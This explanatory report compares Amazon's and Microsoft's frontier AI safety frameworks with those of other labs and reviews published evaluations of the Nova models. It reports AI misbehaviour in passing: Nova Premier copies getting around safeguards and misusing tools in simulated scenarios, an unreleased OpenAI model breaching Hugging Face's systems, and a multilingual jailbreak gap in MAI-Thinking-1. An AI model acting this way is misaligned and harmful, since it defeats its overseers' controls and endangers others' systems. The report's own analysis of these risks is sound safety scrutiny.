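# How Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework were received

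## The Seoul pledge and what a frontier safety framework contains

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from its most capable AI models. In February 2025, Amazon released its Frontier Model Safety Framework and Microsoft released its Frontier Governance Framework. Amazon trains the Nova family of models. Microsoft builds its own models and also distributes OpenAI's. Both companies already had responsible-AI programs, with general rules and reviews covering fairness, privacy, security and similar matters for all their AI products. Each presented its new framework as part of that program. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks earlier, and theirs became the usual standard of comparison.

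### What the companies promised in Seoul

Both policies stem from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on May 21, 2024, the opening day of an international AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies had agreed to them. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company that did not yet have a safety framework would publish one. The company would explain in it when a severe risk, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable", and how it would keep its models below that threshold. If no safeguard could do so, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The frameworks were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

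Companies set their own thresholds. They agreed to take advice from their home governments and other trusted parties "as appropriate", but no outside body had to approve the thresholds, and there was no penalty for breaking the pledge. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, welcomed the pledge in the announcement and said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, stressed transparency about how companies manage the risks. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, linked the pledge to work on responsible AI that the company had begun in 2016.

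Four more companies later joined the original sixteen signers, bringing the total to twenty. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps an index called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By its count, twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025. Six had published nothing, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had issued a policy for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks. Ten of the original sixteen signers, including Amazon and Microsoft, had published the frameworks they promised.

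### The parts of a framework

The twelve documents differ in length and ambition but share a basic structure, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) divides into nine elements.

| Element | Policies with it, of 12 | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | yes | yes |
| Security for model weights | 11 | yes | yes |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | yes | yes |
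| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | yes | yes |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | no | yes |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 | yes | yes |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | yes | yes |
| Accountability | 12 | yes | yes |
| Procedure for updates | 12 | yes | yes |

METR checked whether each element was present, so a brief promise counts the same as a detailed procedure. On this measure, Microsoft's policy has every element and Amazon's lacks one.

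A company first chooses the *risk areas* its framework will cover. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and the three leading labs, lists four criteria for including a risk in a framework. The model must make the danger worse than existing tools do. The harm must be very large, such as tens of billions of dollars in damage. There must be a credible path from the model to the harm, and the harm must happen too fast, or last too long, for the company to wait and react. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks. Many add automated AI research, since a model that can do AI researchers' work could speed up every other danger. Amazon lists these three areas, while Microsoft puts AI research under the wider heading of "advanced autonomy".

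Within each area, the company sets *capability thresholds*, which describe a level of dangerous ability that triggers safeguards or further review. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, if it can meaningfully help a novice (anyone with basic relevant training) create a known biological or chemical threat. Most thresholds are verbal descriptions like this one, though xAI and the coding company Magic rely more on benchmark scores. Amazon calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Thresholds", and Microsoft rates each ability as low, medium, high or critical.

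*Evaluations* measure how close a model is to a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic's biology tests of its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, as METR describes them, included trials of how much the model helped novices, automated tasks on acquiring pathogens and a public set of laboratory questions. Such tests can understate the danger. A model that fails when asked plainly may succeed with better tools, more computing time or a cleverer prompt, and a determined attacker would try all of these. Evaluators therefore have to try them too, a practice called elicitation, but only seven of the twelve companies promise to do so. A model can also gain abilities between one round of tests and the next. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses this with an "alert threshold", which the company sets to flag that a model may reach the dangerous level before its next full assessment.

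A model that crosses a threshold needs *safeguards*. To stop users from using the dangerous ability, the company trains the model to refuse, filters requests and watches for abuse. It also protects the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft by outsiders. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without filters, so safeguards on users do little if the weights are easy to steal.

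The next part of a framework covers the *decision to release*. A model that crosses a capability threshold can still be released. The Frontier Model Forum describes a further test, in which the company asks whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. Amazon asks whether its safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks", and Microsoft asks whether its measures "effectively reduce potential harms". Words like "appropriately" and "effectively" leave much to the company's judgment. Google DeepMind concedes in its framework that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

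If the safeguards fall short, the company is supposed to hold the model back. Nine of the twelve policies contain conditions for stopping a release, and eight contain conditions for stopping development. Stopping development is the stronger commitment because it addresses harm that a model can do before release, when it could be stolen or act on the company's own systems. OpenAI's framework accounts for this with a higher "Critical" threshold, which calls for safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

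OpenAI had to apply that threshold in 2026. In August it announced that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and that another unreleased model had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the classification on September 1. It concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level, and the company required stronger safeguards for its release.

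### Uplift and marginal risk

Most thresholds for weapons depend on *uplift*, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do harm compared with the tools and information already available. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds beyond a baseline, such as models that competitors already offer.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two can differ. Suppose 10 in 100 chemistry students could complete a dangerous procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and 30 in 100 could with a new model's help. The model's uplift over textbooks and search is 20 in 100. But if a rival has already released a free model that lets 28 in 100 succeed, the new model adds only 2 in 100 over that baseline, and its maker could call the marginal risk negligible.

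The choice of baseline can decide whether a model counts as dangerous. For its biology threshold, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These baselines don't change when rivals release similar models. Microsoft, by contrast, assesses uplift over currently available tools, including open-weight models (those whose weights anyone may download). Amazon looks for "material" uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", also without specifying a date.

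There is a reasonable case for a moving baseline. Withholding a model protects few people if attackers can get an equally capable one elsewhere, and a company that holds to a fixed standard may fall behind less careful competitors. The drawback is what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". In the example above, ten successive models that each add 2 in 100 would raise the success rate from 10 in 100 to 30 in 100, though no single company would have added more than a little. The Forum treats whether the baseline should move as an open question.

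The leading labs also consider what competitors do, though mostly at a later stage than Amazon and Microsoft do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable model without comparable protection, but it must first confirm that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must publicly acknowledge the change. Google DeepMind considers rival models when it judges the risk left after safeguards. Amazon and Microsoft make the comparison when they measure the capability itself, so a model that only matches what is already public might never trigger the rest of the process.

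### The three frameworks that serve as the yardstick

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. For each level of capability, early versions specified safeguards that Anthropic had to have in place before it went further. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry and "cannot commit to following" alone. This change is relevant to its earlier promise to pause. Version 3.0 also introduced public Risk Reports on the company's models, some of which are subject to outside review. The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the newest in the November 2026 copy of METR's *Published company policies*.

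OpenAI followed in late 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and uses the High and Critical thresholds described above. It is the least settled of the three documents. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, and in late September it was still working on rules for the safety evidence it wants before training continues.

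Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. The framework covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment (the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions). The latest version the company lists, 3.1 of April 17, 2026, added a lower tier of "tracked" capability levels to catch significant risks before they become severe. When a model reaches a critical level, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

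All three labs have revised their policies since Amazon and Microsoft first published theirs, so a comparison from early 2025 does not describe the documents as of late 2026.

### From pledge to law

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, describes these voluntary documents as a foundation for the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

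The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply, and the Commission lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories. The code's safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. It sets out much the same structure as the Seoul pledge, with tighter wording. Under Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, a company must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

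SB 53 has been in force in California since January 2026. It requires a "large frontier developer" to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers, among other things, its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The main change from Seoul is that a company now breaks the law if it breaks its own published rules, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The company still writes those rules, so a vague promise remains hard to enforce. These duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Amazon and Microsoft easily pass the revenue test, so whether they are covered depends on how much computing power they used to train their own models.

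New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments made it similar to California's law and set it to take effect on January 1, 2027.

A company can meet these duties in a separate document. Anthropic covers SB 53 in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework to address the Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for it. Microsoft had given its own policy the same title fifteen months earlier.

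## Amazon's framework and its use on the Nova models

Amazon's framework is eight pages long, and the last three describe security practices the company already had. In it, Amazon promises not to release a frontier model it has developed if the model reaches a set level of danger and lacks appropriate safeguards. METR gave feedback on the draft.

The document sets three Critical Capability Thresholds:

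- CBRN weapons: the model gives expert-level, interactive instruction that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon".
- Offensive cyber operations: the model would let a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, find new and valuable security flaws and automate their exploitation.
- Automated AI research and development: the model could replace human researchers and fully automate the creation of frontier models that pose severe risks.

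These thresholds are high. A model that helps a trained biologist past the hardest step in making a weapon does not meet the first, because the user is already an expert. The third also excludes a model that does 90% of a lab's AI research, because people still do the rest.

Each area in Amazon's framework has only one threshold, with no warning level below it. OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds give those companies a formal point at which to start preparing. Amazon's framework treats a model just short of a threshold the same as one far below it. Amazon does test models during training, which could give it early notice, but the framework doesn't specify what result should cause concern.

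### From evaluation to release

A model first goes through a *maximal capability evaluation*, which should find the limit of what it can do. Amazon uses automated benchmarks, red teaming (in which specialists try to draw harmful output from the model) and uplift studies, which the framework describes as controlled trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't.

If the model reaches a threshold, the evaluators report it to the senior vice president responsible for the model's development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then review and approve a plan for safeguards, including protection against tampering with them. A second test, the *safeguards evaluation*, checks whether the safeguards work, for instance whether a malicious user can still reliably get dangerous help. Senior leaders consider the results when they make a "go/no-go decision"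 on release. If the safeguards fall short, Amazon doesn't release the model until it has better ones.

Under the framework, only Amazon employees have a say in this process, and one of them runs the team that wants to launch the model.

Amazon's promise also covers only release. The Seoul pledge covered development too, but Amazon's text contains no commitment to stop developing a model or to limit its use inside the company. This gap matters most for automated AI research, because a model that could replace researchers would be most useful to its own developer, which could use it long before any public launch.

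Amazon's more recent public statements have the same emphasis. In September 2026, a spokesperson said that models should come out when they are ready and safe, but did not call for an industry slowdown (Reuters, *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards*, 2026). Two months later, Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, argued that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" (Moore, *Get the foundation right*, 2026).

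### A part of the responsible-AI program

The framework "complements" a responsible-AI program with eight dimensions. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a set of answers to a voluntary international questionnaire, lists them as fairness, explainability, privacy and security, safety, controllability, veracity and robustness, governance, and transparency. The framework is part of a company-wide governance program in which a central team coordinates policy, while other teams write requirements for the people who build AI products and check their progress.

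This arrangement lets Amazon address severe risks without creating a new bureaucracy and draw on security that already protects its very large cloud business. The framework's appendix describes hardware tokens for logging in, two-person rules for code changes, and servers designed so that no employee can get into their core components.

But it's hard to tell what extra protection a dangerous model would receive. The framework's example safeguards are all current ones, such as filtering training data, training the model to behave as intended and screening prompts and answers. Amazon Science's *Amazon Nova and our commitment to responsible AI* describes much the same training as a way to make Nova fair, private and accurate. The appendix calls existing security controls a baseline for stronger measures that Amazon was still designing. The framework doesn't say what those measures are or how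 strong an attacker they would have to withstand.

### Claude falls outside it

The framework applies to "frontier models developed by Amazon". Amazon also sells other developers' models, including Anthropic's Claude, through its cloud service Bedrock. Claude is subject to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Amazon's framework adds no second check before Amazon offers Claude to customers. Amazon does have duties as a host, and AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* describes, for example, how Bedrock protects model weights. But the framework has no rule for what Amazon should do if a hosted model crosses one of Amazon's thresholds.

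It makes sense to leave this to the developer, which can test a model during training and change how it behaves. But it means that Amazon's framework covers the weaker models in its catalog. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's AI work, said the company's models "haven't been at the frontier" (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*). Amazon has also committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, which gives it a large financial interest in Claude.

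### How Amazon tested two Nova models

Amazon has published detailed evaluations of two models under the framework. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi et al., 2025) covers what was then the company's most capable model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli et al., 2026) covers one of the best reasoning models in the next generation. Amazon researchers wrote both papers. Two outside organizations also took part in the evaluations. Nemesys Insights assessed CBRN risks, and METR assessed automated AI research. Both papers conclude that its model was below all three thresholds and safe to release.

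The table gives the benchmark scores in percent, with the older Nova Pro for comparison.

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology knowledge) | 82 | 84 | 82 |
| WMDP-Chem (hazardous chemistry knowledge) | 63 | 66 | 71 |
| ProtocolQA (fixing errors in lab procedures) | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| BioLP-Bench (the same, with open-ended answers) | 11 | 23 | 24 |
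| Virology Capabilities Test (virology lab problems) | 15 | 30 | 29 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges), unguided | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Cybench, guided | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

The largest gains in biology came on practical laboratory problems. Both newer models beat expert virologists on the virology test, where the experts average 22.1% even with internet access. That doesn't mean either model could guide a novice to a working weapon, and neither paper names a score that would cross the threshold. The conclusions therefore depend heavily on the tests with people.

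#### CBRN weapons

Nemesys wrote 120 prompts to test Premier, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and ways of delivering an agent. Three experts independently scored each answer. Premier refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the remaining 78 directly, including 44 that experts had said it definitely should not answer. Krishna and colleagues reported that it failed to refuse 61% of such prompts. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

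Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats. Amazon's framework has no lower warning level at which that finding could have formally triggered more safeguards.

The study covered only biology. The evidence on chemical weapons came from a multiple-choice test, and the paper gives no comparable results for radiological or nuclear weapons. The threshold concerns uplift, but the study had no comparison group working without the model, so it measured the quality of Premier's answers instead. Nemesys called the analysis exploratory.

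Nemesys's uplift study of Nova 2.0 Lite was much larger than the previous round, with nearly 800 participants, and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The model stayed below the overall CBRN threshold but gave meaningful uplift in the radiological area, where it improved the scientific and technical parts of attack plans. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for relevant topics, though the framework didn't require it to.

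This is the best evidence that the process can change how Amazon releases a model, but Krishna and colleagues give the study only one paragraph. They don't report the size of the radiological uplift, how Nemesys divided the participants into groups, the tasks participants attempted, or any new test after Amazon added the safeguards. Readers therefore can't check whether the uplift was "meaningful" or whether it fell short of the threshold.

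#### Offensive cyber operations

On Cybench's 40 challenges, Premier solved one without guidance, the same as Nova Pro, and Nova 2.0 Lite solved four. Amazon calls this a 7.5% improvement, which is the difference in percentage points. The number of challenges solved quadrupled, though from only one. With guidance, the number doubled from three to six. Lite did best on the easier challenges and often failed to turn a correct analysis into a working attack.

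Amazon's own security teams carried out the further tests of Premier. They tried to get the model to write malware that would evade detection, and to find flaws in old versions of open-source software that developers had since fixed. The paper gives no success rates, but reports that the model deflected requests or content filters activated when discussions turned to advanced techniques.

This is useful evidence about safeguards, but a maximal capability evaluation is supposed to measure what the model can do without them. In one Cybench challenge, filters stopped Premier before it could finish an exploit, so its failure doesn't show that the task was beyond it. Other failures may well have reflected a lack of skill, but readers can't distinguish the two kinds of failure using the published material.

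For Nova 2.0 Lite, testers used Hack The Box, a training platform with realistic company networks. The model worked first alone, then with added context where it had failed, and finally alongside a person. In cloud security, its help improved results marginally, within 10% of the human baseline. Amazon concluded that Lite did not give moderately skilled attackers material uplift, but did not state how many people took part or how they performed. Neither paper names an outside evaluator for cyber operations.

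#### Automated AI research

Both models attempted tasks from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning engineering problems. In one task, they had to repair a damaged language model. Premier worked out much of the damaged model's structure but submitted a version that crashed during scoring. Lite copied in parts of the wrong size and didn't fix the mismatch. On another task, Lite designed a model but overlooked the need to train it.

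Amazon also tested copies of Premier in 100 simulated scenarios where they cooperated or competed. Automated judges flagged unsafe behavior, such as misusing tools or getting around safeguards, in 56% of the scenarios, compared with 33% for Nova Pro. Krishna and colleagues attribute the increase to Premier's ability to handle more complex interactions and report that none of the behavior crossed a threshold. They don't break down what the judges flagged, so it's unclear how serious the behavior was.

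METR reviewed transcripts from six RE-Bench tasks and found that every solution by Premier either didn't work or fell well short of the reference solution. METR agreed that the model was below the threshold. But safety filters had been on during the simulated scenarios, and METR recommended repeating some tests with the filters off to rule out that the model was performing below its real ability.

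For Lite, METR again relied mainly on results that Amazon supplied. Amazon also gave METR information to help rule out a severe underestimate of the model's abilities and to put an upper limit on how long Amazon could have used the model internally before release. The information about internal use partly addresses the gap in the framework, since METR was asking about a period that Amazon's promise doesn't cover. The paper doesn't give the length of that period.

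METR's published statement on Lite covers only automated AI research. In the introduction to their paper, Krishna and colleagues claim more broadly that external reviewers agreed the model was "safe for public release". The paper names no outside reviewer for cyber operations, so its evidence doesn't fully support that claim.

### Revisions and newer models

Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year and to update it "as necessary". It doesn't appear to have published a revised version by December 2026, and the Nova 2.0 Lite evaluation still cites the original. Amazon may have reviewed the framework without changing it, and it didn't promise to publish the outcome of its reviews. It may also have put newer rules in a separate document for California's SB 53, as Anthropic did.

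The detailed evaluations have come out after the models. Premier launched in April 2025, according to labindex, a website that tracks AI companies, and its evaluation followed in July. AI Accountability Lab's *Amazon Nova 2* dates Nova 2.0 Lite to December 2, 2025, eight weeks before its evaluation. In the framework, Amazon promises safety information "in connection with" a launch. Shorter model documentation could satisfy that promise, but early customers didn't have the full results.

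Amazon's technical report describes four models in the Nova 2 family, of which Lite is the only one with a known public evaluation under the framework. Amazon had planned reports on others as they became generally available. In July 2026, it began retiring most of its main Nova models, including Premier, to concentrate on a single new frontier model (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*).

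On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, a model for software engineering and other long tasks. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, and anyone can download its weights, as KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) explains. Amazon can't recall downloaded copies, yet its framework has no special rules for publishing weights. Amazon may publish the weights of any model that is below all three thresholds.

It isn't clear whether Amazon tested Ergo against those thresholds first, which is a serious question for cyber operations. Amazon (2026) reported at launch that Ergo scored 74.2% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, slightly above the 71.2% of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. Ergo was well behind Astra on several other tests, and being good at writing software doesn't necessarily make a model good at breaking into it. But Ergo is much better at programming than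 the models Amazon was comparing with its thresholds a year earlier.

Amazon's moving baseline for uplift could also affect the answer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model, beats Ergo on most of the public benchmarks in Amazon's comparison, so Amazon could judge that Ergo adds little uplift.

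## Microsoft's framework and its position as OpenAI's partner

Amazon tests its frontier models directly for dangerous abilities, while Microsoft first screens its models with general benchmarks and runs more demanding tests only on those that do unusually well. The first version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) sets out this process for CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy.

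### From screening to release

Under the 2025 version, Microsoft screened a model if its developers were aiming for frontier capabilities or expected it to have them. It also screened any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to pre-train. The screening benchmarks cover six general abilities, including scientific reasoning, software engineering and tool use, but none measures knowledge of weapons. Microsoft treats general ability as an early sign of dangerous ability, and plans to switch to more direct tests as those improve. It runs the screen during pre-training, after pre-training, and before release, then at least every six months.

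A model goes on to a deeper assessment only if it shows "frontier capabilities". A footnote defines these as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one general ability, or performance beyond the frontier in most of them. This is another baseline that moves as competing models improve. A model that only caught up with the best rivals wouldn't meet the definition, so Microsoft could release it without testing whether it helps people make weapons.

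The deeper assessment includes elicitation, in which testers use resources similar to those a real attacker would have. Microsoft then considers factors outside the model, including the tools already available. It rates the model low, medium, high or critical in each area.

Under Microsoft's framework, a model rates medium for CBRN weapons if it gives a PhD-level expert some help with a known threat. It rates high if it meaningfully helps that expert with a novel threat, or helps someone with a general science education develop and deliver a known one. It rates critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. Amazon's single threshold, which leaves out help to experts, is closest to Microsoft's critical level.

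Microsoft can release a model rated low or medium under its ordinary responsible-AI rules. A model rated high or critical needs more safeguards, such as refusal training, monitoring and a gradual release to trusted users. Microsoft then tests the model again, and the rating must fall to low or medium.

Microsoft bases the security of a model's weights on the model's rating before safeguards, which is sensible because a thief could get around the safeguards. For models rated high, it promises protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders, but doesn't mention hackers working for governments. It promises its strongest security for models rated critical, but acknowledges that the necessary practices still need work.

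The Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program, or their delegates, make the final decision on deployment. They receive a written case that the risk is low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy it securely. As at Amazon, no one outside the company has a role in the final decision. Microsoft promises to publish the model's risk classification, and the process is subject to internal audit and board oversight.

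Microsoft promises that if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until it can. Unlike Amazon's promise, Microsoft's covers development, but Microsoft decides what counts as sufficient mitigation.

### A model that works alone for days

The two companies' thresholds differ most clearly on autonomy. Suppose a model can complete a software project that would take a person three days, noticing its own mistakes and working without help. It can't run an AI lab, and people still choose the research questions and plan the large training runs.

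This model rates high on Microsoft's scale, which sets that level at "multiple days' worth of generalist human labor". Microsoft would have to strengthen security, add safeguards and test the model again before release. The model doesn't reach Amazon's threshold because it can't replace human researchers, so Amazon could release it without a safeguards evaluation. Amazon's process begins roughly at Microsoft's critical level, which is full automation of AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labor.

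But Microsoft's rule is harder to apply than it looks. To release the model, Microsoft would have to bring its rating down to medium, meaning the model can do a few hours of work but needs a person's help with complex errors. Refusal training can stop a model from explaining how to grow a pathogen, but it can't easily make a coding agent less able to work alone without removing the reason to buy it. Microsoft may count limits in the surrounding product, such as human approval for important steps, but it doesn't explain which measures would lower an autonomy rating.

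### The case for a wider program

Microsoft argues that testing models is necessary but not enough, because many harms depend on the product that contains the model, the people who use it, and local laws and norms. The company therefore governs models and products together. A separate process for frontier models lets it concentrate on the few that might be severely dangerous, without placing the same demands on small models built for speed. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* answers, Microsoft likewise presents the Frontier Governance Framework as a set of additional steps within its general program.

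Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features under that program between July 2025 and June 2026, along with more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. Over the same year, the company rebuilt its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook for AI teams, so that teams working on frontier models would meet the framework's requirements by following their normal rules. Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, lead a council that oversees the program.

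Like Amazon, Microsoft can use an established program instead of building a new bureaucracy, but most of that program's reviews cover other kinds of harm. When Microsoft reviewed Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, its main concerns were users getting around the safeguards, hidden instructions in outside content, harmful output and errors. Those concerns are reasonable for an office assistant, but even thousands of similar reviews would reveal little about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

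### What changed in February 2026

The February 2026 version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps the sequence, the ratings and the promise to pause. It mainly changes the scope and schedule.

| Subject | 2025 version | 2026 version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | CBRN weapons, cyber operations, autonomy | Adds loss of control and harmful manipulation, without thresholds | Tighter, but incomplete |
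| Models to screen | Those expected to be at the frontier, or above 10²⁶ operations | Those covered by frontier AI laws, plus heavily fine-tuned models | Mixed |
| Meaning of "frontier capabilities" | Defined in a footnote | No definition | Looser |
| Repeat of deeper assessments | At least every six months | When a deployed model's risk changes materially | Looser |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months | Looser |
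| Outside evaluators | Involved "as appropriate" | Experts independent of the model's developers decide on their involvement | Tighter |
| Publication of changes | "Where appropriate" | Within 30 days for material changes | Tighter |

*Loss of control* means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Harmful manipulation* means a model distorts people's behavior or beliefs at scale. Microsoft was still researching how to test for both dangers and how much risk to accept. Until it sets thresholds, no test result can give a model a high rating in either area. The general promise to pause could still apply, but Microsoft would have to recognize the problem without a defined standard.

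Microsoft loosened the framework most clearly by ending the fixed six-month repeat. A model can become more dangerous after release even if Microsoft doesn't change it, because users find better prompts and build better tools around it. Microsoft still repeats the general screening every six months, which may catch some of this, but those benchmarks don't directly measure dangerous abilities. In the change log, Microsoft attributes the new schedule to "emerging industry standards".

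The new scope includes models covered by the EU AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Microsoft's old computing threshold. But Microsoft no longer promises to screen a model simply because its own staff expect it to be unusually capable. Lawmakers now largely determine which models the policy covers, and they could narrow its scope by weakening the laws.

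Microsoft says in the transparency report that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy", but that is hard to reconcile with the new schedule and scope. Microsoft may still repeat its assessments every six months, but it no longer promises to.

### Microsoft's own frontier models

Microsoft had little need for such a policy while OpenAI supplied its strongest models. Goldman and Kahn report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (2025) that the original partnership limited what Microsoft's AI unit could do. The companies revised the deal in late 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft provides update on its AI efforts following OpenAI partnership change* (2025) reports that, days later, Microsoft announced a team to develop superintelligence, AI that outperforms people across a broad range of tasks.

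In June 2026 the unit's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, announced seven models developed in-house and described plans for a "superintelligence lab" (Suleyman, *Building a hill-climbing machine*, 2026). One of the models, MAI-Thinking-1, is a reasoning model that Microsoft trained from scratch without using the outputs of other companies' models. *MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026), the technical report, describes it as competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range Anthropic model, on many benchmarks.

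Microsoft's red team and outside vendors tried to break MAI-thinking-1's safeguards before release. They found, for example, that the model answered some harmful requests in Yoruba, Telugu or Burmese that it reliably refused in English. Microsoft AI added attacks in the affected languages to the safety training, which closed much of the gap. But Microsoft AI considered structured tests of dangerous capabilities and uplift "out of scope for this release". Its *MAI-thinking-1 model card* gives no rating under the framework and refers readers to the technical report for safety results.

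This probably doesn't break the framework. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. MAI-Thinking-1 uses about 34.7 billion parameters at a time and trained on 33.55 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning:

6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations

That estimate is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and far below California's 10²⁶. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, so the model may be closer to the EU threshold than estimated. Even if Microsoft did screen the model, it might well have stopped there, because the model's performance matched that of mid-range rivals.

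Although Amazon's framework has higher thresholds, the company published tests of the comparably modest Nova 2.0 Lite in all of the framework's three risk areas. There is no similar evidence for MAI-Thinking-1 that would let outsiders judge how Microsoft applies its ratings. Larger models would be harder to leave out, because a successor trained with about 14 times as much compute would pass California's compute threshold, and Microsoft AI plans to train at larger scales.

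### The OpenAI models Microsoft sells

Neither version of the framework mentions OpenAI. Microsoft writes in the 2026 version that the policy "governs first party frontier model development". An OpenAI model that can work alone for days could therefore reach Microsoft's customers without a rating from Microsoft, while the same ability in a Microsoft model might prevent its release. Amazon's policy has the same gap for Claude.

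Microsoft screens another developer's model only if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the compute the developer used to train it. If OpenAI had trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, for instance, Microsoft would have to use more than 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune it.

When Microsoft doesn't know how much compute went into the original model, it uses a default limit of one third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴). That is nearly half the estimated compute for MAI-Thinking-1 before reinforcement learning. Adapting a model for a product normally takes far less, so most OpenAI models that Microsoft customizes would stay outside the framework.

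OpenAI's models still go through other reviews. OpenAI assesses severe risks under its own Preparedness Framework, and Microsoft then applies its Responsible AI Standard to the platforms and applications that use the model. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft’s 2025 Responsible AI Report Shows Deeper Governance and Global Reach* describes tighter checks before Microsoft deployed major models, especially those in its Azure OpenAI service. Microsoft can add filters, monitor for abuse and refuse to launch a product. None of this commits Microsoft to publishing its own rating of an OpenAI model's weapons or cyber abilities, or to acting when OpenAI rates a model Critical.

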